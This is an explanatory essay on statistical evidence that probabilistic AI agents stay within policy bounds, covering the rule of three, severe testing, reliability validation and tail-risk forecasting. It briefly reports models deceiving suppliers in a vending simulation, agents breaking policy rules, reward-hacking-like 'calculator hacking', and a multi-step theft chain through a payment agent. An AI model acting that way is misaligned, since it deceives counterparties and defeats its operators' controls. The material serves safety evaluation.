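# What Counts as Adequate Evidence That a Probabilistic System Stays Within Bounds

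## What it means to say that a system stays within bounds

A probabilistic system can act differently in two identical situations. One example is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending messages or moving money. Operators often want to say that such a system stays within bounds. A boundary here is a rule that divides what the system may do from what it may not, and a violation is an action or sequence of actions that crosses it. Even after a million runs without a violation, the next run could contain one. Auditors, medical statisticians and computer scientists have had to decide how much evidence is enough in such cases, and their answers differ partly because they were making different claims.

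### Why the same request can lead to different actions

An agent's variability starts in the language model, which writes text in small units called tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder may draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. The surrounding program reads the finished text as an action, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

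Small differences can grow in that loop. Suppose that, just before a payment, the model assigns probability 0.999 to a token that starts an account lookup and 0.001 to one that starts the transfer immediately. One run in a thousand then skips the lookup, even though the request, the model and the instructions are the same.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws makes a model's output reproducible if the operator also holds constant its weights, input, decoding procedure and numerical environment. A deployed agent rarely runs under these conditions, because databases change and web services time out. Even a decoder that always takes the top-scoring token can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends partly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.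 *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these last digits can determine which token is selected when two have nearly equal scores.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The agent passed 24 of the tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Two runs can also reach the same outcome by different paths, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome separately from consistency of path. A boundary may apply to the outcome or to the path.

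### A payment agent with two rules

A hypothetical agent in a manufacturer's accounts department reads invoices, writes to suppliers about prices and deliveries, and makes 10,000 payments a day. Under Rule A, it may pay only accounts on an approved list. Under Rule B, it must never mislead a supplier.

A program can check Rule A by comparing each account number with the list before the order goes to the bank. Checking Rule B takes judgement. If the agent writes that other suppliers charge less, someone has to find out what they charge and for which goods, and judge how the reader would understand the sentence.

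Real rules for agents divide in much the same way. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies of three test suites, covering customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant (a language model had written the medical rules). They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and that nearly all of those needed only simple checks. Much of the remainder resembled Rule B. For example, an instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it requires someone to decide what counts as asking, even though it looks exact. An engineer could instead require the customer to type the word "compensation", which a program can check, but that would be a different rule.

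The model alone can't be relied on to follow either rule. Hong and colleagues found that when the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, the agent violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. For Rule B, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three current models that each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

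### Five claims in one sentence

"The agent stays within bounds" can express at least five claims, which the table states for Rule A.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute claim | The agent will never pay an unlisted account | One such payment, at any time |
| Rate claim | At most 1 payment in 100,000 goes to an unlisted account | More violations than chance could plausibly produce at that rate |
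| Forecast | With a probability of at least 95%, none of the next 10,000 payments will go to an unlisted account | No single day's result; a series of such forecasts that fail clearly more than 5% of the time |
| Record claim | The agent paid no unlisted account from January to March | One such payment in those months |
| Blocking claim | The payment software stops every order to an unlisted account | One order that gets through, or proof that one could |

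The absolute claim that the agent will never pay an unlisted account covers a future with no end date, so no number of correct payments can establish it. The claim can also come true by luck. If the agent's violation rate (the probability that a given payment is a violation) is one in a billion and the company retires the agent after a year, the agent will very probably never have paid an unlisted account, although nothing prevented it from doing so.

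A rate claim can be true even when violations occur. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the agent would pay about 36 unlisted accounts a year and the claim would still be true. A single wrong payment in February makes the absolute claim and the record claim false, but not the rate claim. Evidence against the rate claim would be many more violations than the stated limit predicts. In a million payments, that limit allows ten violations on average. If the payments are independent of one another and the true rate is at the limit, fewer than one in a million such trials would produce thirty or more violations.

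Rates also need a unit. For Rule A, the obvious unit is the payment. For Rule B, it might be the message or the whole negotiation, since a series of true messages can together create a false impression. A limit of 1 violation in 100,000 messages is much weaker than a limit of 1 in 100,000 negotiations.

If each payment independently has the same probability p of being a violation, the probability of no violation in the next N payments is (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 10,000, that probability is 90.5%. So the rate claim in the table can be true while the forecast below it is false. To support the forecast, the rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 195,000 for one day, or about 1 in 71 million for a whole year.

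Record claims concern a finished period, so they are already true or false. A program can compare all of the roughly 900,000 payments from January to March with the approved list as it stood at the time, but somebody has to read the correspondence to check Rule B. Both claims are about what happened, which may differ from what anyone noticed. In 78% of the observed failures in the airline tasks that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no error message appeared. A clean record, meaning a set of actions in which nobody found a violation, is therefore evidence for a record claim but not the same thing. We can't conclude anything about April from either unless we also assume that April will resemble the months before it.

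The blocking claim is about the software around the agent. The agent may try to pay unlisted accounts a hundred times a day, and the claim stays true as long as every attempt fails. If the agent never tries, the claim is untested. If the claim covers only payments to unlisted accounts, an agent that can add accounts to the approved list can send money to a thief while the claim remains true, which defeats the purpose of Rule A. Nobody can honestly make a blocking claim for Rule B as written, because no program recognises every misleading sentence. A company could block messages that quote a price missing from its database, but that would prevent only one of many ways to mislead a supplier.

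Hong and colleagues' results show how much a rate claim can differ from a blocking claim. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20% on one of their test suites. That large reduction brings us no closer to a guarantee that the agent cannot cancel a flight already flown, which a few lines of code in the booking tool would provide.

### Evidence as a ratio and evidence as a severe test

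What would count as evidence for any of these claims? One standard answer compares how well two rival hypotheses predict the result of a test. Let H be the claim that the agent is safe, in whichever of the five senses, and E the result. The likelihood ratio is

P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The statistician I. J. Good explains in *Weight of Evidence* that the odds on H after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. He calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence, because the logarithms of separate results can be added like weights on a scale. Alan Turing, Good's colleague in wartime codebreaking, proposed the deciban as its unit. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought it was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The biostatistician Richard Royall later defended the likelihood ratio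 as a measure of evidence for people who would rather not assign H a starting probability.

Suppose 95% of safe agents pass a check, but so do 90% of unsafe agents. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who thought an agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should raise the probability of safety only to 51.4%. Reporting only the 95% figure would make the check look stronger than it is. If just 5% of unsafe agents passed, the ratio would be 19, and the same person would move from 50% to 95%. Failing the original check is more informative than passing it, because 5% of safe agents fail compared with 10% of unsafe ones, so a failure halves the odds of safety.

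The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a minimal requirement for evidence in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A result that agrees with a claim is no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no capacity to reveal flaws. A pass supports a claim to the extent that the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. A severe test of the payment agent would therefore probably have shown a violation if the agent were unsafe. The weak check catches one unsafe agent in ten, so presenting a pass on it as proof of safety would be assurance theatre, a procedure whose result would have been much the same had the system been unsafe.

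One of Mayo's cases comes from cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. Researchers built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help which patient, and validated it on data they had held back. According to a student who raised the alarm, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another centre kept the training and test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance. An engineer who reruns each failed test payment until it succeeds, and files only the last run, spoils the test of the agent in the same way.

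The two accounts of evidence agree about the weak check but disagree about whether it matters how the tester obtained the data. Suppose a vendor keeps running test payments until the share of violations falls below the promised rate, then stops. The likelihood ratio depends only on the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so the vendor's stopping rule does not affect it. Mayo holds that the rule matters a great deal, because it gives an unsafe agent many chances to fall below the promised rate, whereas a test of fixed length gives it only one. In a 2025 article, Mayo criticizes tests that use Bayes factors, the Bayesian form of the likelihood ratio, because stopping rules do not affect them, and notes that their defenders accept this description. Mayo has the stronger case for safety claims, at least where the tester profits from a pass, because the buyer needs to know how often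 an unsafe agent would have produced the same report.

### Confidence in a method and probability of a claim

Test reports often state results "with 95% confidence". For a violation rate, this usually refers to an upper confidence bound, a value computed from the data by a method whose results fall below the true rate in at most 5% of uses. The 5% describes the method over many uses, so a particular bound of 1 in 10,000 does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the equivalent reading of intervals the fundamental confidence fallacy and quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, rejecting it.

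A method that ignores the payment agent shows why. It draws a whole number from 1 to 20 at random and sets the upper bound on the agent's violation rate to zero if the number is 20, and to 100% otherwise. The bound falls below the true rate in at most one case in twenty, so it meets the definition, but it gives no information about the agent. Morey and colleagues use a similar example, an interval that is either the whole number line or empty.

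Sensible methods leave the same gap between the method's confidence and the claim's probability, but it is harder to see. Suppose 1,000 agents, 900 of them unsafe, take the better check from above, which 95% of safe agents and 5% of unsafe ones pass. Then 95 safe agents and 45 unsafe ones pass, so nearly a third of the agents that pass are unsafe, although the check errs on only 5% of either group. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than one in a thousand of the agents that pass would be unsafe. Getting from the method's confidence to the claim's probability requires a starting probability, and people seldom all agree on one for a new AI agent.

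Trained people often confuse the two. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

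### When many observations count as few

Most of the arithmetic above assumed that payments are independent, meaning that once we know the agent's violation rate, the outcome of one payment doesn't help us predict the next. Similarly, Good's weights add in their simple form only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both if H is true and if it is false.

Agents easily violate the assumption that runs are independent and all have the same probability of passing. In the 87-task test in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the agent passed 19.3% of individual runs. Under that assumption, it would have passed five out of five runs on about 3 tasks in 10,000, but it did so on 13.8% of tasks. Some tasks were easy for the agent and many were hopeless, so a second run of the same task mostly gave the same result as the first. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework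 for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between repeated attempts from the variation between tasks.

The usual correction for clustered samples estimates how much information is lost when runs repeat the same tasks. If there are n runs in all, with m runs per task, and a share ρ of the variance lies between tasks, the runs carry about as much information on the average score as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. In that test ρ was 0.78, so the 435 runs carried as much information as about 106 independent ones. A thousand trials of the payment agent on one test invoice can provide little more information than single trials on a handful of different invoices.

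Clustering also changes what a violation rate implies about a given day. Suppose again that the payment agent averages 1 violation in 100,000, or about 36 a year. If these occur independently, roughly one day in ten contains at least one. But a single forged supplier file might cause all 36 in one afternoon, once a year. The average rate is the same in both cases, while the probability of a clean day tomorrow rises from 90.5% to 99.7%. A clean record is less reassuring when violations cluster, because eleven months out of twelve would show no violations whether or not a burst was coming.

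### How much is enough

No likelihood ratio is adequate in itself, because, as Good remarks, the right action usually or always depends on utilities as well as evidence. Let G be what the company gains by using the agent if it is safe, and L what it loses by using the agent if it is not. On average, the company gains from using the agent when the odds that it is safe exceed L/G. If the loss is 19 times the gain, a 95% probability of safety is just enough. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the company needs 99.9%. Starting from even odds, the better check raises the odds of safety enough to meet the first threshold but leaves them more than 50 times too low for the second. Refusing a safe agent means giving up G, so if L is small enough, the weak evidence is sufficient.

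The calculation uses averages, which works for harm that the company can reverse. If the bank can recall a wrong payment for two days, the company can begin on modest evidence, with low payment limits, and learn from the first violation without losing much. If the money can't be recovered, or a supplier has already closed a production line because of a false statement, the company learns too late to prevent the harm. Hong and colleagues argue, using leaked patient databases and irreversible transactions as examples, that when one incident can do severe damage, the operator needs to know whether certain actions can be ruled out. A rate claim may be enough for small recallable payments, but a transfer of the company's entire cash reserve needs a blocking claim. Under Rule B, if no full blocking claim is available, a person may have to approve the message before it goes out.

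### Three fields with long practice

Financial auditors mostly judge a finished period, usually from a sample of its transactions. When they test a control, such as a second signature on large payments, they compare the results with a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviation at which they would still rely on the control.

In clinical trials, evidence accumulates while patients are still taking the drug. A monitoring committee compares the results so far with a stopping boundary, a limit that the trial's designers set in advance. If the results reach that limit, the trial should be halted or reviewed. The statistical analysis has to account for the committee checking the results repeatedly.

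In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a program called a monitor reads a system's actions as they happen and reports or blocks those that break a formally stated rule. This requires no sample, but every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the monitor must be able to recognise violations of the rule as the system runs.

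## How much a record without violations proves

Suppose the manufacturer tests its payment agent on n invoices, and none of the payments goes to an unlisted account. That record puts an upper limit on the violation rate, and that limit depends almost entirely on n.

### The rule of three

For independent payments, the probability of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, falls as the violation rate p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

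(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Violation rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time in which the payment agent makes that many payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 9 minutes |
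| 1% | 299 | 43 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 300 days |

How much a record without violations proves depends on the violation rate it is meant to rule out. An agent with a violation rate of 1% would commit at least one violation in 300 payments 19 times in 20, so 300 payments without a violation are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would get through the same 300 payments without a violation 99.7% of the time, so the record is almost no evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. In general, 3/p trials without a violation are 20 times as probable for an agent that never breaks the rule as for one that breaks it at rate p, which in Good's terms is a weight of evidence of 13 decibans.

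Drug safety specialists use the rule of three when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and warns that a drug with no observed cases may still carry the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule accounts only for the number of patients, and assumes that someone noticed every violation, that violations were independent, and that the tests resembled real use.

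### From a rate to a clean year

The company probably cares more about what will happen next year than about the rate. The next N payments have at least a 95% chance of all being clean only if the rate p satisfies (1 − p)^N ≥ 0.95, so p can be at most about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3/(0.051/N) clean trials, or 58.4N using unrounded figures.

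The company would need 584,000 tests without a violation for a single day of 10,000 payments, and about 213 million for a year of 3.65 million payments. Collecting the year's record through ordinary use of the agent would take more than 58 years.

The factor of 58 is ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95, so it is the same for every agent and every period, but it depends heavily on the two percentages. A company that accepted an even chance of a clean year, still at 95% confidence, would need 4.3N clean trials, or about 16 million. One that wanted 99% for both would need 458N, or about 1.7 billion.

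### Starting from a belief about the rate

The Bayesian version of the calculation begins with a probability for every possible rate and updates it as the results come in. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest case in the eighteenth century. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start, the probability that the next m trials will all be clean, given that the first n were, is

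∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For m = 1, this gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as the rule of succession. For m = n, it gives slightly more than one half. After a million clean payments, then, there is about an even chance that the next million will be clean too.

To raise that chance to 95%, n has to be about 19 times m. For a clean year, the company would need 69 million clean tests instead of 213 million. The Bayesian figure is lower because the calculation averages over all the rates that are still plausible, and that average is only about a third of the upper confidence bound. The factor of 58 came from requiring a 95% chance of a clean year even if the rate was as high as the bound.

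Few people would regard all rates as equally probable for a commercial payment agent. That would mean starting with odds of 999 to 1 that the agent pays an unlisted account more than once in a thousand payments. Someone with good reason to expect a lower rate would reach 95% sooner, but that reason must come from something other than the clean record.

No finite record brings the upper bound on the violation rate down to zero. A million clean payments have a probability of 1 if the rate is zero and 0.999999 if it is one in a trillion, so the record is almost no help in telling the two rates apart. Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that an agent with n clean payments makes m more without a violation is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the probability that the agent will never commit a violation is zero however large n is. Someone who gives some initial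 probability to the agent being perfect can avoid this result, but needs to justify that probability.

### One failure in a billion

Aviation engineers have worked with this arithmetic for decades. The best-known requirement for civil airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

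In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing such software would take. They took a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. By the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than required.

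Developers usually repair each fault they find during testing, so one could try to predict the final version's reliability from the trend across repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

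Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Early on, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the mean. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures for later. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a fresh period of clean running before they can trust the repaired program. A developer who retrains an agent's model after each violation faces the same problem, and can't simply add the old version's clean runs to the new version's.

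Littlewood and Strigini derive a counterpart of Laplace's result for a program that has run for t hours without failure. An observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for a billion more.

The general formula also allows for prior belief. In its simplest form, a favourable belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so after t hours of testing without a failure, the median time to the next failure is b + t. Suppose an engineer wants a median of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. The prior belief must be worth the other 999,000 hours. The engineer has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins, and the test adds only 0.1% of the required hours.

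The developer's history gives little support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to development methods. If all ten products built with a method have met the standard, the probability that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12. The remaining one in twelve chance of missing the standard is far too high to support a claim about probabilities measured in billionths. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. AI developers also lack one for successive models.

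Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could, at the time, validate such extreme reliability in complex software before extensive use. Among other things, they recommended designing the surrounding system so that such validation is unnecessary. They cite British nuclear guidance under which a plant's safety analysis may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that failure rate with about 30,000 trials without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. For the payment agent, checking account numbers against the approved list could be one such mechanism.

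Later writers often read the paper as setting a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading of their paper nearly twenty years later, in a review titled *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Faster and cheaper computers had already moved it by making very long simulated tests practical. Once testers can run enough trials, they have more reason to worry about whether the simulation is faithful and the program judging the results is correct.

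### Can simulated agents be tested fast enough?

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion, for a slow system that testers can run quickly. If a mission involves k inputs, each test takes R seconds and the permitted probability of failure per mission is P, the expected time to the first failure in testing is about Rk/P. At a tenth of a second per test, that is 1.14 million years for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for a system that receives one an hour, and 16 days for a system that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much in practice, because slower systems usually compute for longer on each input, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

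The payment agent makes a payment about every nine seconds, but the company can test it faster by running many low-cost copies at once. If a simulated payment takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies can finish 213 million tests in about two and a half days. At a tenth of a cent per test, this would cost $213,000. For Rule A, the ban on paying unlisted accounts, a program can check each result instantly.

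Checking the messages is the bottleneck for Rule B, which forbids messages that mislead suppliers. A person who spent one minute on each of 213 million messages would need nearly 1,800 working years. Another model could read them instead, but it would miss some violations, and the calculation above assumes that none are missed.

The simulation also has to be accurate enough for such small rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count several kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they compared these forecasts with the rates in real traffic. They estimated that the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect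 a new kind of misaligned behaviour was about 0.003%, which is also the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean trials.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases forecast per 100,000 conversations and 35.2 later found, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved differently in simulation. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents depend on tools for nearly everything they do, so tests with simulated payments could have similar errors. If the true violation rate were 21 times the simulated one, an estimated 95% chance of a year without violations would actually be 34%.

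Simulated agents therefore fit the exception in terms of speed, at least when a program can check the rules. The company can run enough trials to support a limit of 1 in 71 million for the simulated agent. Whether that limit also holds for the real agent depends on the simulator, and more trials in the same simulator won't show whether it does.

### Harm that takes several steps

Some harm requires a chain of actions. To steal money through the payment agent, a thief might have to get it to register a false supplier, change the bank details, raise the payment limit and release the payment. Agents rarely complete the whole chain in tests, so evaluators often test each step, or milestone, separately by starting the agent from a state prepared for that step. A result is clean if the agent fails to take the harmful step.

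Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the value of these results depends on what happens to the agent's progress when it fails. They reanalysed a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Each model tried each milestone ten times and never succeeded. They asked how many attempts a model could make in real use before the probability of completing all four milestones might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

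Forty failures do not rule out a success probability of 8.8% at every milestone, because an agent with that probability would still fail all forty tests 2.5% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can finish only by succeeding four times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00006. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could start, so the probability of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised this limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof.

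If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs any four successes, even with failures in between. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty clean tests now support only ten attempts.

The gap widens with more attempts. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles it if a failure erases all progress, but can multiply it by nearly 16 if the agent keeps its progress. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests in the first case and about 16 million in the second. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones, which give results between these two.

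A company can use this result when it designs the payment software. If the software discards a half-finished supplier record whenever a check fails, instead of leaving the false supplier in the database, the thief has to start again and the company can make a much stronger claim from the same tests.

Twelve hundred tests for a million attempts looks far better than the rule of three, but the improvement comes from multiplying the probabilities of the four steps. Multiplying is safe only if the agent's chance of passing each step, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance in the prepared test. The tests cannot check this assumption. It fails if one trick works at every step. Suppose every attempt succeeds in a share r of campaigns and no attempt succeeds in the rest. The agent then completes a two-step task with probability r, but multiplication gives r². The assumption also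 fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a route around a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates built from milestones were lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

### Certificates for regulators

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then has to show, without examining the model's internals, that the system's failure probability is below that limit.

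The proposal relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. It can therefore estimate the probability of failure even if none of the copies caused a failure. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

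Hoeffding's inequality applies to any average of n independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 95% confidence, t is about 1.22/√n. Because this margin shrinks only with the square root of n, the inequality is a very poor tool for rare events. After 3,000 trials with no failures, Hoeffding's bound on the failure rate is 2.2%, while the rule of three gives 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 15 billion failure-free trials with Hoeffding's inequality and about 300,000 with the rule of three.

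Levy and Perl use a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence as an example and say that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance. The standard formula gives 2.3 × 10^18 measurements, even if all of them are zero. At a million measurements a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Simple counting would need 4.6 billion trials without a violation. The formula requires so many more because it also has to hold for widely scattered measurements, whereas results that are nearly all zero hardly vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is notoriously conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

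The normality assumption is a separate weakness. In tests on networks small enough for exact calculation, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities. That is accurate enough to estimate a failure rate of 5%, but not one in a billion. When researchers added random typing errors to language models' inputs, the scores often failed the test for normality even after transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2% of the truth, but Levy and Perl accept that such cases can't be formally certified. They suggest choosing a nearby set of inputs for which the scores are normal. If the payment agent's developer did that, the certificate would cover different inputs from the ones suppliers send.

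### Making rare violations common

Running each test only once can miss violations that have a small probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

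Measuring such probabilities by brute force takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted results equal the original model's rate of harmful answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It works well only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If the altered model rarely produces one of those kinds, a small sample will probably contain no example of it, and the estimate will be too low.

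In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They score a batch of prompts by how badly the model behaves, keep the worst fraction, generate similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeat. If one prompt in ten survives each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

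The probabilities apply to prompts that a mathematical procedure assembles from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use. The method also needs a graded measure of how bad each result is. Answer length is one, but a payment either goes to a listed account or doesn't. To apply the method to Rule A, the company would need a measure of how close the agent came to paying an unlisted account.

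### Forecasting from near misses

The probability of a violation on each input can serve as that measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

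Suppose the company estimates the probability of a wrong payment for each of 1,000 invoices. One invoice in 100 has a probability above e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The exponent halves when the number of invoices grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 invoices will have a probability of about e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the worst of 100,000 about e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the company had run each of the 1,000 invoices once, it would almost certainly have seen no violation.

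Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

The main tests used model-written queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The company can use a forecast like this to see that trouble is likely at scale, but an error of a factor of 50 either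 way is too large to support a claim that the rate stays below a fixed limit.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. For the payment company, that would be the range from 3,650 test invoices to the 3.65 million it handles in a year. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users, however, adapt their queries, and they can do so without knowing which ones were in the test.

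Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

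They separate three possible causes of error in the forecast. Random variation in the few highest test scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. If the line bends beyond the range of the test, the forecast can be too high or too low. The forecast will be too low if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test missed, even when the test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. The line is then fitted only to the scores of ordinary inputs.

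Since a better forecaster can't recover information that the test lacks, Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead, training them so that their highest risks would fall along the forecast line. In a game where a model has to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new tests by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of a leak. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs. If one supplier file in a million contains a forgery that fools the payment agent, and neither the training set nor the test set includes one, the company may get no warning of it, even if it measures every other file precisely.

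## Audit sampling: judging a finished period from a sample

An auditor who tests a payment control often checks about 60 payments from a whole year. If none has an error, the rule of three shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%. Auditors have good reasons to accept such a loose limit, but most of them come from the rest of the audit, and someone testing an AI agent may have nothing comparable.

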